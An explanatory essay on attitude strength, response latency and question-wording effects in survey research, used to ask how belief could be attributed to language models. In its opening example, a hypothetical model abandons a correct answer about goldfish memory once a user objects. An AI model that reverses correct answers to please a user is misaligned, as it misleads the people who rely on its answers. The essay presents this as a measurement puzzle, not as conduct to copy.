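# Attitude strength and accessibility as a graded basis for attributing belief to language models

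## What attitude strength is, and the problem it might solve

In social psychology, attitude strength is how durable a person's attitude is and how much it affects what the person thinks and does. Psychologists use the concept to explain why some opinions last for decades and decide how people vote, while others disappear by the next interview. It may also help with the newer problem of determining whether a language model believes anything and, if so, what.

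A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers fit it to very large amounts of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. The input text, called the prompt, contains the user's question plus any instructions and earlier conversation. The answer probability is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, such as "Yes", as the continuation of that prompt. The program usually draws its words at random according to these probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question.

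Suppose a user asks such a model whether goldfish can remember things for months, and it says they can. In a fresh conversation, the user asks whether it is true that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds, and the model agrees. Or the user replies to the first answer with "I don't think that's right", and the model apologizes and reverses itself. It seems wrong to say that this model believes goldfish have long memories, since its answer changed with the phrasing. But it also seems wrong to say that it has no belief about this, if it gives the correct answer under most phrasings and uses it when giving advice about an aquarium. A yes-or-no verdict groups this model either with models that keep their answer under any wording or with models whose answers follow no pattern.

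### Attitudes, beliefs and the attribution of belief

Attitude research does not apply directly to belief, because an attitude is an evaluation, whereas to believe a statement is to take it to be true. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of an object, person, issue or idea. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, find that evaluation is the one constant in the field's many definitions. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, give the example of the belief that capital punishment deters crime. This is a belief because it links an object to an attribute, whereas favoring or opposing capital punishment is an attitude. Someone can hold the belief and still oppose capital punishment.

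The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that social psychologists have traditionally preferred the word "attitude" where others would write "belief". Philosophers call belief a "propositional attitude", using "attitude" for any stance toward a proposition, such as hoping or doubting that it is true. From here on, "attitude" always means an evaluation.

Attitudes and beliefs do have a connection. In one classic theory, the expectancy-value model, an attitude *A* is the sum of a person's beliefs about an object's attributes, each weighted by how good or bad the attribute is:

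*A* = Σ *b*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Here *b*ᵢ is the probability the person assigns to the object having attribute *i*, and *e*ᵢ is the person's evaluation of that attribute. Someone who thinks it 0.9 probable that a vaccine prevents an illness (worth +3) and 0.2 probable that it causes a fever (worth −1) has an attitude of 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5. Not every attitude comes from beliefs. Tormala and Rucker note that people come to like a nonsense word just by seeing it repeatedly, without needing any belief about it.

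The difference between beliefs and attitudes matters most for how they change. Most theorists expect a belief to respond to evidence. If a person keeps a belief despite conclusive evidence, the belief is very durable, but something has gone wrong. An attitude such as liking goldfish doesn't have to respond to evidence in this way. Any measure of belief adapted from attitude research therefore has to distinguish the effect of rewording a question, which gives no reason to change the answer, from the effect of a good argument, which does.

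Belief attribution is the judgment that a person or system believes a given statement. People usually base it on speech and behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates this with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what goes on inside Rudolfo's head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Philosophical theories differ on whether behavior is enough, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that language models might count as believers under more of those theories than people once thought. Unlike the goldfish model, however, Rudolfo behaves consistently, which makes his case easier in one respect.

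### Converse's all-or-nothing account

Survey researchers ran into the same difficulty with people more than sixty years ago. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse examined a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

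Little of this turnover seemed to come from people changing their minds. Smith (1981) gives two reasons in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed. First, the national totals hardly moved, so real changes of opinion in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost exactly. Second, answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart, although real changes should accumulate over time.

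Converse proposed what he called a "black and white" model. On any given issue, some people hold an opinion that is perfectly stable. Everyone else answers as though tossing a coin. Survey researchers call an answer of the coin-tossing sort, with no settled opinion behind it, a nonattitude. The arithmetic is simple if one assumes two equally likely sides. Let *s* be the share of people with fixed opinions. They all repeat their answer, and half of the others repeat theirs by luck, so the share on the same side twice is

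*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

Setting this equal to 0.65 gives *s* = 0.30. By this estimate, 70 percent of the sample had no opinion to report. A quarter of these coin-tossers, or 17.5 percent of the whole sample, would still have given the same answer in all three interviews. An analyst could estimate how many such people there were, but could not tell them apart from people with real opinions.

The model also makes a testable prediction. Anyone who switched sides between the first and second interviews must be answering at random, so that person's second answer should not help predict the third. The prediction fit the data almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electrical power. It fit less well on the other questions, and Converse attributed the poorer fit to a small additional group who had really changed their minds. The near-perfect result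 is somewhat weaker evidence because he had chosen that question for the test as the one that seemed most likely to fit. He also admitted some discomfort with dividing the public so rigidly.

Critics read the same data differently. In 1974 John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued that most people had stable attitudes and that their answers just varied around them. In 1975 Christopher Achen attributed this variation to vague questions, and in 1979 Robert Erikson concluded that the evidence ruled out the model in its literal form. But vague questions cannot be the whole explanation, because when Converse looked only at people who had brought up an issue on their own, their answers to the same questions were much steadier, almost as steady as party loyalty.

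There is other evidence that some people answer survey questions without having much of an opinion. Smith cites an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, which asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When interviewers did not mention "don't know" as an option, 4.7 percent gave that reply, compared with 22.4 percent when they did. In an earlier study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14 and 47 percent of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the question.

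Smith himself thought that attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum. Some respondents have no idea what the question refers to. Among those who understand it, some do not care, some form a sincere view on the spot, and some have had weak and confused feelings about the matter for years. It is hard to say which of these cases count as nonattitudes.

The same dispute arises for language models, with few changes. If a model's answer shifts with the wording of a question, the model may have no settled attitude, or it may have one that the question measures badly. We cannot determine which is true from answers to a single phrasing.

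### Strength and its predictors

Converse divided citizens into those with real opinions on a particular issue, whom he called an "issue public," and those without. Attitude strength replaces these two groups with a scale. Political scientists spent the decades after Converse's work looking for ways to identify issue publics, as Miller and Peterson (2004) describe in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*. Meanwhile, social psychologists were struggling with evidence that attitudes often predict behavior poorly. Researchers in both fields concluded that strong attitudes are the ones that matter.

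The standard definition comes from Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who proposed in 1995 that an attitude is strong to the degree that it is durable and has an impact. Durability means that the attitude persists over time and resists change, and impact means that it guides behavior and affects how a person processes information. *Attitude strength and consumer behavior* (Siev and Petty, 2026) still defines strength in essentially these terms.

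Durability and impact are awkward to observe directly. One has to wait, or argue with people, or follow them to the polling station. Researchers therefore rely on properties that tend to go with strength and are easier to measure. The main ones are these:

- Extremity: how far the attitude lies from neutral.
- Accessibility: how readily the attitude comes to mind, which researchers usually judge by how fast a person answers.
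- Certainty: how sure the person feels of the attitude.
- Importance: how much the person cares about it.
- Knowledge: how much the person knows, or thinks they know, about the subject.
- Moral conviction: how far the person sees the attitude as a matter of right and wrong.
- Ambivalence: holding favorable and unfavorable evaluations of the same thing at once, which tends to go with weakness.

Tormala and Rucker warn against confusing these properties with strength itself. Strong attitudes last by definition, but whether attitudes held with certainty last is an empirical question, and the answer can depend on conditions. Siev and Petty report conditions in which the usual pattern for certainty and ambivalence reverses.

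The predictors of attitude strength are also distinct from one another. The correlations among them tend to be modest, and statistical analyses do not trace them to a single underlying factor. Experimenters can make a person more certain without making them less ambivalent. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that strength itself is only an umbrella term for several outcomes, which have different causes and arise through different psychological processes. If they are right, a single strength score for a person or a language model could hide important differences among these outcomes.

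### Probability, professed certainty and robustness

It is easy to confuse how probable or extreme an answer is, how sure the speaker claims to be, and how hard the answer is to change. Suppose two neighbors, Ruth and Omar, both think the local pharmacy is open on Sundays, and each puts the probability at 0.8. Ruth has read the opening hours on the pharmacy's website. Omar has walked past on many Sundays and found it open about four times in five. When asked, Ruth says "Definitely, I looked it up", and Omar says "Usually, I think". Then a friend mentions that the website is years out of date, which undermines Ruth's evidence but not Omar's.

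A formula from early research on belief, which Albarracín and colleagues reproduce, allows one to work out what should happen next. The probability of a conclusion *C* depends on a premise *A* as follows:

P(*C*) = P(*A*) · P(*C* | *A*) + P(not *A*) · P(*C* | not *A*)

Let *C* be "the pharmacy is open on Sundays" and *A* be "the hours on the website are current", and suppose both neighbors initially give *A* a probability of 0.8. Ruth relies mostly on the website. She gives *C* a probability of 0.95 if the website is current and 0.20 if it is not, so her overall probability for *C* is 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80. Omar relies on the website very little. His corresponding probabilities are 0.82 and 0.72, so his overall probability for *C* is also 0.656 + 0.144 = 0.80. Once the friend has ruled out *A*, Ruth's probability for *C* drops to 0.20 and Omar's to 0.72.

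Both neighbors started with a probability of 0.8. Ruth said she was more certain, but Omar's answer was more robust, and you couldn't have told this from the probability or their tone of voice. With an attitude, extremity takes the place of probability. Ruth might rate the pharmacy as superb after one visit and Omar might rate it as fairly good after fifty, and a single rude exchange at the counter would probably damage Ruth's opinion more.

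A language model's answer probability belongs with the first quantity, but it is a probability of words. How likely a model is to write "Yes" depends partly on how the prompt is phrased, and it may differ from the probability the model gives to the statement's being true. If a user asks how confident the model is and it writes "95 percent", that figure is the second quantity, and it is generated text like any other. The third quantity, robustness, takes many prompts to measure, because a model can give an answer a probability of 0.99 under one prompt and 0.01 under the next. These prompts ask the same question in other words, with irrelevant or misleading context, after an objection, or after an argument.

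Persistence over time, one of the two parts of durability, has no close counterpart in a language model. People's attitudes last or fade over months in which they read, talk and forget. A model's parameters stay fixed until a developer trains it again, so an identical prompt will produce practically the same probabilities next year. Only a change to the prompt or further training can disturb them. Researchers can, however, ask a model the same question a thousand times in separate conversations, with no memory of the earlier ones. Converse had only three interviews, two years apart, and could not tell a person with a settled opinion from one who answered at random and happened to give the same answer each time. A thousand repetitions make random answering easy to detect, but researchers still have to change the wording to find out whether a steady answer is also robust.

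## Accessibility: how fast an attitude comes to mind and whether it guides behavior

In 1982, the social psychologist Russell Fazio and his colleagues proposed that the time people take to state an attitude indicates how strong it is. Miller and Peterson credit Fazio with much of the way researchers now measure accessibility.

### An attitude as a link in memory

In Fazio's model, an attitude is an association in memory between an object and an overall evaluation of it. The word "cockroach" brings disgust to mind much as "bread" brings up "butter". The evaluation can come from beliefs about the object, feelings, or past experience with it.

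*Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) describes a continuum of how strongly a person associates an object with an evaluation of it. At one end, the person has never evaluated the object. For example, someone who ignores college basketball has no opinion of most of its coaches. Further along, the person has an evaluation but may need some effort to retrieve it. At the far end, the evaluation comes to mind as soon as the person sees or hears of the object, even if they are busy with something else. Fazio calls this the attitude-nonattitude continuum, adapting Converse's distinction between attitudes and nonattitudes.

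The model also leaves behavior out of the definition of an attitude. Some older definitions required behavior to match, so a person who acted against a stated view had no attitude. That made it impossible to ask why people only sometimes act on their attitudes. Fazio argues that whether they do depends partly on how strong the association is.

Psychologists measure response latency, the time between a question and its answer, because a person with a strong association has an evaluation ready as soon as the question names the object. A person without one takes longer because they have to think of some considerations and reach a verdict. In telephone surveys, researchers usually start the clock when the interviewer finishes the question, though some start it when the interviewer begins reading. Miller and Peterson know of only one study that compared the two methods, and it found no systematic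 difference.

Latency is still only indirect evidence for Fazio's model, because people who answer a question are trying to evaluate the object, whereas the model claims that strong attitudes come to mind even when nobody asks for them. To test this claim, experimenters show the name of an object, such as strawberries, followed by an adjective such as "beautiful" or "hideous", which the participant classifies as good or bad as quickly as possible. If "strawberries" brings a pleasant evaluation to mind, the participant should be quicker with "beautiful" and slower with "hideous". In experiments from 1986, Fazio and his colleagues chose the objects for each participant according to how fast that person had rated them earlier. Objects that participants had rated quickly had a larger effect on how fast they classified the adjectives, which suggests that latency is a reasonable proxy for automatic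 activation.

Fazio, Williams and Powell (2000), in *Measuring Associative Strength*, extend this reasoning to beliefs. Believing that a candidate is a Democrat, for example, links an object (the candidate) to an attribute (the party). They tested their measures on brand names, using 93 students and 24 product categories. Some students listed all the brands they could think of for a category such as toothpaste, and others pressed a key to say whether a given brand belonged to it. The rest saw the category name and then tried to recognize a brand name as the dots covering it slowly disappeared. Seeing the category name helped students most with the brands that other students had listed early or confirmed quickly. Response speed can therefore show how firmly a person connects an object with an attribute, but not whether the person would give up the belief on learning that it was false.

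### The puzzle experiment

In one of the 1982 experiments described by Tormala and Rucker, Fazio and his colleagues randomly assigned people to state their attitudes toward a set of puzzles either once or three times. The second group rated the puzzles on one form and then copied their ratings onto two more. The experimenters then timed everyone answering questions about the same puzzles, and the people who had copied their ratings answered faster.

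The design is useful because copying a rating tells people nothing new about the puzzles and gives them no reason to like the puzzles more or less. If the researchers had only timed people and found that the faster ones acted more consistently with their attitudes, those people might also have had more practice with puzzles, cared more about them, or been quicker at everything. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly between the two conditions, apart from chance, so the gain in speed must come from the repetition.

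The repetition might only have made the puzzles more familiar. Jones and Fazio, in *Consumer Choice Behavior*, describe later experiments that control for this by showing participants every object equally often. Participants evaluated some objects and answered a neutral question about others, such as whether the object was animate. Only the number of evaluations differed, and more evaluations led to stronger automatic activation. Repeated exposure without evaluation can even weaken activation. In experiments from 2007, participants read words such as "holiday" and "disease" aloud up to 40 times in a task that gave them no reason to evaluate the words. Those words then activated attitudes less than control words did, and the difference was still there a day later.

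A second difficulty is that repetition may affect predictors of strength other than accessibility. *Self and Attitude Strength Parallels* (DeMarree, Petty and Briñol, 2007) cites evidence that people who express an attitude repeatedly can become more extreme or more certain. If they later act on that attitude, accessibility may not be the only reason.

Powell and Fazio (1984), in *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, had people express an attitude zero, one, three or six times. Repetition made the attitude come to mind faster, but the first few expressions helped more than the later ones.

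An advertising experiment from 1989 comes closer to showing an effect on behavior. According to Jones and Fazio, people who saw an advertisement four times liked the product no more than people who saw it once, but their brand choices matched their attitudes more closely. Repetition seems to have increased the influence of their attitudes on what they chose.

### Voters and shoppers

The best-known field study of accessibility concerns the 1984 US presidential election between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. In June and July, Fazio and Carol Williams recruited shoppers at a mall for a short opinion survey. The shoppers listened to recorded statements and pressed one of five buttons, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One statement was "A good president for the next four years would be Ronald Reagan", and another was nearly the same but named Mondale. A marker on the tape started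 a clock at the candidate's name, and the button press stopped it. Starting the day after the election, they telephoned the participants and asked whether they had voted and for whom.

Among the people who had answered quickly, attitudes toward Reagan accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in voting more than three months later (a correlation of about 0.89). Among those who had answered slowly, the figure was 44% (a correlation of about 0.66), so even their attitudes predicted their votes fairly well. A similar study of the 1990 Ontario election timed people as they said which party they expected to vote for, and again the faster answers predicted votes better.

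The gap may have arisen because the slow answerers changed their minds between July and November, or because they kept their attitudes but gave them less weight when they voted. The first would be a lack of durability and the second a lack of impact, and the voting figures do not show which occurred. Jones and Fazio emphasize durability. But the participants also judged the candidates' performance in a televised debate, and the fast answerers' judgments again followed their attitudes more closely, which suggests that impact played some part.

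Nobody assigned these voters to answer quickly or slowly, so their results are open to confounds that the puzzle experiment avoided, including importance. Miller and Peterson report experiments in which making an issue more important to people also made their attitudes more accessible, but increasing accessibility did not increase importance. Caring a great deal about the election may therefore have led people both to answer quickly and to vote consistently with their attitudes.

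In *The Role of Attitude Accessibility in the Attitude-to-Behavior Process*, Fazio, Powell and Williams (1989) measured participants' attitudes toward 100 products in the laboratory and timed their answers. Each participant could then choose five of ten products arranged on a table in two rows of five. People's choices matched their attitudes better when those attitudes were more accessible. People also tended to favor products in the front row, although the order was random, and this tendency was stronger among those with less accessible attitudes.

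The row effect is perhaps the more interesting of the two. People who have no ready evaluation of a product have to form one at the table, and whatever is most noticeable can influence it. However, this finding is about table layout and does not show that people with accessible attitudes are also less affected by changes in a question's wording.

Tormala and Rucker also cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín, which pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. It found that attitudes predicted later behavior better when they were easy to recall and when they were stable. Direct experience with the object and frequent reporting of the attitude seemed to help by making it more accessible, while confidence and one-sided information seemed to help by making it more stable. These findings support the laboratory experiments but are weaker evidence, because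 they compare studies that may have differed in other ways. They suggest that accessibility is only one of the reasons an attitude predicts behavior.

### The MODE model

Fazio's MODE model ("Motivation and Opportunity as DEterminants") describes when an accessible attitude decides what a person does. In the spontaneous case, an evaluation comes to mind when the person encounters an object. The evaluation affects how the person sees the object, and the person approaches or avoids it accordingly, perhaps without thinking about the attitude. If no evaluation comes to mind, behavior depends on the person's impression of the object at the time.

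The alternative is to deliberate by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of the particular action. This takes effort, so people need a reason to do it, such as fear of making a serious mistake. They also need enough time and attention. If either the motivation or the opportunity is missing, they rely on the attitude.

In 1990, David Sanbonmatsu and Fazio tested this with two imaginary department stores. Participants read descriptions that made Smith's sound good overall and Brown's sound bad, except that Brown's had the better camera department. Later they had to say where they would buy a camera. Someone who relied on a general attitude would choose Smith's, while someone who recalled the details would choose Brown's. The experimenters gave some participants only 15 seconds to decide and others as long as they liked. They also told half of the participants that they would have to justify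 their choice to others. Participants who had unlimited time and expected to justify their choice were more likely to choose Brown's than those with only one of these conditions or neither.

In this experiment, the attitude led people to the wrong store. They had formed it sensibly from the information they received, but it was an attitude toward the store as a whole, and they were only buying a camera. An attitude can therefore guide behavior strongly without guiding it well.

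Accessible attitudes also influence people who deliberate, because they affect how people interpret the evidence. In a 1989 study of capital punishment, participants rated the scientific quality of research on whether it deters crime. The correlation between participants' attitudes and their ratings was below 0.18 among those with less accessible attitudes, and ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 among those with more accessible ones. Accessible attitudes can also make changes harder to notice. In experiments with photographs of students, some participants repeatedly rated how attractive the students were, while others estimated their height. Both groups recognized the original photographs equally well, but the group that had rehearsed its attitudes had more trouble noticing when a photograph had been subtly altered.

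The model applies to survey answers too. Fazio treats what people say about their attitudes as behavior, so motives can affect how they report the evaluation that comes to mind. A respondent may want to be polite, or may check a first reaction against a principle they value. A considered answer may therefore be a worse guide to the automatic evaluation than a hasty one, even if it better predicts what the person would do after similar thought.

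### Why the relation is not a straight line

Most of these studies report the link between attitudes and behavior as a correlation, which treats each step on the attitude scale as equally important. Christopher Bechler and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2021, in research that Tormala and Rucker summarize. Bechler's team asked people to rate real candidates for the US Congress from 1 (extremely against) to 9 (extremely in favor), with 5 as neutral, and a few weeks later asked them how they had voted.

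Between 1 and 4, more favorable attitudes made little difference to the vote. The curve rose steeply between 4 and 6, then was fairly flat again from 6 to 9. Moving from slight dislike to slight liking changed people's behavior much more than moving from slight liking to enthusiasm. Tormala and Rucker suggest that people treat liking and disliking as different categories, so a difference across the neutral point seems larger to them than an equal difference on one side of it.

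The shape of the relationship between attitude and behavior probably depends on the behavior. Voter turnout should follow a U-shaped curve, because people with extreme attitudes in either direction have more reason to vote. Tormala and Rucker suggest that buying a car might require a very favorable attitude, so the curve would stay flat until close to the top of the scale. Researchers who reported only a correlation could then conclude that attitudes hardly mattered, even though nobody bought a car without a very favorable one.

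A fair comparison of fast and slow answerers therefore needs groups with similar distributions of attitudes. Otherwise, a group with more people on both sides of neutral can show a higher correlation between attitude and vote, even when the two groups would act identically at every point on the scale. The curve also gives a reason not to use extremity as a substitute for strength, since the difference between a rating of 7 and a rating of 9 may have almost no effect on the vote.

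### Are attitudes stored, or constructed on the spot?

Fazio's model assumes that people keep at least some evaluations in memory. Schwarz and Bohner (2001) argue in *The Construction of Attitudes* that people usually work out an evaluation when someone asks for it, using whatever information is in their minds at the time. Respondents rarely search their memories thoroughly. They stop as soon as they can form a judgment that feels certain enough.

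In one of Schwarz and Bohner's examples, researchers asked people which party Colin Powell, a widely respected general, had recently joined. These people then rated the Republican Party more favorably than people who had not been asked about him. People asked instead which party had invited him to run for president, an offer he declined, rated the party less favorably. Schwarz and Bohner explain that the first question led people to include Powell in their picture of the party, while the second led them to judge the party against him, which made it look worse. It is hard to see how either group could simply have been reporting a stored evaluation.

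The constructionist view can also explain why many answers are stable. Some information comes to mind in nearly every situation, and some only because a recent event or question has called it up. A person who relies mostly on the first kind will reach much the same judgment each time. In an influential model of survey answers by the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from those that are easiest to recall. Miller and Peterson note that answers can be stable under this model too, because a person whose considerations about a president are all negative will give a negative answer whichever ones come to mind.

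Fazio accepts that people construct some attitudes, particularly toward things they have never thought about, but he disputes the claim that they construct all of them. Part of his evidence is that attitudes affect how people classify adjectives or what they notice on a screen, even when the task gives them no reason to evaluate anything. He also cites a 1993 experiment in which people explained the reasons for their attitudes. Explaining an attitude often shifts it toward whatever reasons the person happens to mention. The shift was smaller among people who had initially answered quickly, although their reasons fitted their original attitudes no better than the slow answerers' reasons did.

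His other arguments are more general. If people evaluate a car by considering its attributes, they need evaluations of those attributes, and if they construct these too, the process never ends, so some evaluations must already be in memory. It would also be strange for people to learn from experience that two and two make four, and stop counting each time, yet forget every evaluation they reach.

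The regress argument doesn't fully support Fazio's view, because it shows only that people must store some evaluations. They could store evaluations of comfort and price and work out their verdict on the car afresh. The 1993 experiment is also compatible with construction, since people who answer quickly may just have a steadier set of considerations to draw on. The puzzle experiment is harder for a strict constructionist to explain, because copying out a rating rehearses the verdict but not the reasons for it. Schwarz and Bohner themselves call the strict version unrealistic, noting that people can remember that a film was boring after forgetting everything else about it. Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can store attitudes and retrieve them later, but may construct others when needed. Researchers still disagree about how often people do each, and Schwarz and Bohner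 think it is surprisingly difficult to design a test that would settle the question.

The meaning of accessibility depends on which account is right. If a person has stored an overall evaluation, a fast answer indicates a strong link between the object and that evaluation. If the person is constructing one, a fast answer indicates that the first few considerations to come to mind pointed the same way. Speed could predict behavior in both cases, because someone who constructs the same judgment at the mall and in the voting booth will act much like someone who remembers it. But a situation that brings different considerations to mind could change a constructed judgment, and the earlier response time would not predict that change.

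Fazio allows for a third possibility, which largely removes the contrast between storing and constructing attitudes. In a neural network, an attitude can be a pattern of activity rather than a separate item in memory. The network produces this pattern anew whenever it encounters the object, using connections shaped by past learning. A language model has no direct equivalent of a person's hesitation, but it also produces each answer anew from learned connections. On this account, a strong attitude is one that those connections reproduce in roughly the same form when the input changes slightly.

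## Whether strong attitudes resist changes of wording: 27 survey experiments

If a strong attitude is one that people report consistently under slightly different conditions, rewording a survey question should be a good test of an attitude's strength. In survey research, a response effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, form or order of the questions, and such effects are often large.

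In 27 experiments reported in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) found that rewording a question shifted the answers of people with strong attitudes about as much as it shifted everyone else's. For decades, most researchers had assumed that response effects occur mainly among people with weak opinions. Stanley Payne wrote in 1951 that people who felt strongly would give about the same answers even if a question was heavily loaded on either side, and Converse thought that the form of a question probably mattered most where attitudes were least settled. Krosnick and Schuman traced this assumption back to 1940 but could find only three earlier studies that had tested it, with inconsistent results.

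### Why firm opinions ought to survive rewording

Krosnick and Schuman had expected the common assumption to hold, for three reasons. One was that strong attitudes tend to be more extreme. Many people think "forbidding" something is harsher than "not allowing" it, so a person who mildly dislikes speeches against democracy might say no both to forbidding them and to allowing them. Someone who detests such speeches will say yes to forbidding them and no to allowing them. Fewer people with strong attitudes should therefore give answers that depend on the wording.

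Accessibility was another reason to expect strong attitudes to resist changes of wording. A person whose evaluation is clear and comes to mind easily doesn't need clues from the question, while a person with faint or conflicting feelings may settle on whichever side the question emphasizes.

Their remaining reason was that strong attitudes tend to resist persuasive messages, so they should also resist a one-line argument inside a question. Some questions contain such arguments, like one that asks about a law requiring police permits for guns and adds that it might interfere with citizens' rights.

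### The experiments

Between September 1974 and April 1984, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center telephoned national samples of American adults. In each experiment, interviewers read one version of a question to a random half of the sample and another version to the other half. Any difference between the two halves' answers had to come from the change in the question or from chance.

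Interviewers then asked everyone about the strength of their attitude. Some surveys asked how strongly people felt about the issue (intensity), some asked how much it mattered to them when they voted for Congress (importance), and some asked how certain they were or how easily their opinion could change (certainty). The researchers could then compare the size of the response effect between people with strong attitudes and people with weak ones.

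In 23 of the 27 experiments, the change to the question had a statistically significant effect on the sample as a whole. The average shift was about 13 percentage points, which is large enough to test whether strong attitudes resist such changes. The table gives the results for each type of change. A positive number means that people with weak attitudes shifted more, as the researchers expected.

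| Change to the question | Example | Experiments | Extra shift among people with weak attitudes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Will US oil run out soon, or last? | 4 | +2.8 |
| Order of the questions | Two questions about legal abortion | 5 | +2.8 |
| Tone | "Forbid" or "allow" speeches against democracy | 2 | −10.0 |
| Adding a counterargument | Police permits for guns | 9 | −2.8 |
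| A statement to agree with, or a choice of two | Causes of crime | 4 | −5.4 |
| Offering a middle option | Penalties for marijuana | 3 | +17.2 |
| All experiments | | 27 | −0.4 |

The overall difference of −0.4 points means that people with strong attitudes shifted slightly more. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in five (p = .82). Four experiments used two measures of strength, which makes 31 tests. Of these, 15 came out in the expected direction and 16 in the opposite one.

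These figures imply a margin of error of about three points. Strength may therefore have reduced the average response effect slightly, but people with strong attitudes would still have shifted by more than ten points.

The middle-option experiments are the exception. In February 1976, interviewers asked whether penalties for using marijuana should be more strict or less strict, and for half the sample they added "or about the same as they are now". Offering this option raised the share giving that answer from 7.7% to 17.2% among people who felt strongly, and from 14.9% to 38.1% among the others. Krosnick and Schuman attribute this difference to extremity. People with weak attitudes are more often near the middle, but they rarely say so unless the interviewer offers a middle answer.

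For three types of change, people with strong feelings shifted more, on average, than people with weaker ones. In one survey, 59.6% of people with strong feelings agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 42.7% picked individuals when the interviewer offered the two as alternatives. That is a shift of 16.9 points, compared with 9.7 among people with weaker feelings. The shift was also larger among people who felt strongly in all three repetitions of the experiment. The average for tone is less trustworthy because its two experiments had conflicting results. In the first, "forbid" and "allow" produced answers 17 points apart among people who were very certain and about 19 points apart among the rest. In the second, which measured intensity, the gap was 21.7 points among people with strong feelings and practically zero among the others.

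One weakness of the design is that the strength question came after the attitude question, so the wording might have affected which people described their attitudes as strong. The researchers checked this in 32 comparisons and found that the two halves of the sample differed significantly in only four, with no consistent direction. They also put both versions of a question to the same people several months apart. Adding a counterargument to a question about compulsory union membership shifted answers by 8.5 points among people who had initially reported strong feelings, and by 7.6 among the others.

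### A result that failed to repeat

The abortion experiments at first strongly supported the common assumption. Interviewers asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Fewer people say yes if the interviewer has just asked about a case where the baby is likely to have a serious defect.

In August 1979, putting the birth-defect question first instead of second lowered support from 68.1% to 58.0% among people who were very certain of their views on abortion, and from 67.8% to 39.9% among those who found the issue difficult. Dividing people by how important the issue was to them gave a similar result, with shifts of 7 points when it was important and 23 when it was less important.

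The researchers repeated the experiment in January 1981, October 1981 and July 1983. The order of the questions mattered every time, but certainty no longer made much difference. The shifts were 15.1 points among certain respondents and 17.8 among uncertain ones in the first repetition, 7.6 and 12.1 in the second, and 25.0 and 22.0 in the third.

In a similar experiment on trade, interviewers asked whether Japan should be allowed to restrict imports of American goods. More people said yes if the interviewer had first asked whether the United States should be allowed to restrict Japanese goods. Here the shift was larger among people who were more certain (30.7 points) than among those who were less certain (22.7 points).

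Krosnick and Schuman found nothing that set the 1979 survey apart and concluded that its result was probably due to chance. If they had stopped after that survey, they would have reported that certainty reduces the effect of question order by almost two-thirds.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The oil question, which strictly speaking measured a belief and not an attitude, seems at first to show that certainty protects people from response effects. Interviewers told respondents that some people thought the oil would be used up in about 15 years, while others thought there would still be plenty in 25, and asked which view was closer to right. More people chose each answer when they heard it last.

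Certainty seems to have halved the effect of the order in which respondents heard the options. Among those who said they were very certain, 7.8% answered "used up" when they heard that option first and 16.7% when they heard it last, a shift of 8.9 points. Among those who were not very certain, the share rose from 28.7% to 47.0%, a shift of 18.3 points. A repetition in 1983 found the same pattern, with shifts of 6.0 points among the very certain and 12.8 points among the rest.

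Even so, the researchers' statistical test found no significant difference between the groups. It compared them in log-odds, not in percentage points. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

A share of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. For a share of 7.8%, the odds are 0.078/0.922, or about 0.085, and the log-odds are −2.47. The other shares work out as follows:

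| | "Used up" heard first | "Used up" heard last | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 7.8% (−2.47) | 16.7% (−1.61) | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Not very certain | 28.7% (−0.91) | 47.0% (−0.12) | 18.3 | 0.79 |

The respondents who were certain shifted slightly more in log-odds. Hearing "used up" last multiplied their odds of choosing it by about 2.4, compared with 2.2 for the others.

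To see how the two scales can give different results, suppose each respondent leans to some degree toward one of two answers, and hearing an answer last pushes everyone the same distance toward it. The push changes the answers only of people who were close to the dividing line. There are many such people when opinion is evenly split, but few when 92% of respondents give the same answer.

If a change of wording adds 0.8 to the log-odds of an answer, it raises that answer's share from 50% to 69%, from 90% to about 95%, or from 99% to about 99.5%. A group that starts at 99% therefore looks almost perfectly robust in percentage points, even though its log-odds change as much as those of an evenly divided group. The same applies to a language model's answer probabilities when researchers reword a prompt.

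A pollster who wants to know how many answers the wording could change needs percentage points, and by that measure the certain respondents were more stable. Log-odds are better for asking whether certainty weakened the wording's push on respondents, and the oil survey gives no sign that it did. The certain respondents seem to have been more stable because most of them were further from the dividing line.

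The survey was too small to settle the matter on either scale. In percentage points, chance would produce a gap between the groups as large as the one observed about one time in six. In log-odds, the estimated difference is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 either way. Krosnick and Schuman say that low statistical power does not explain their result, but that seems too confident for this one experiment.

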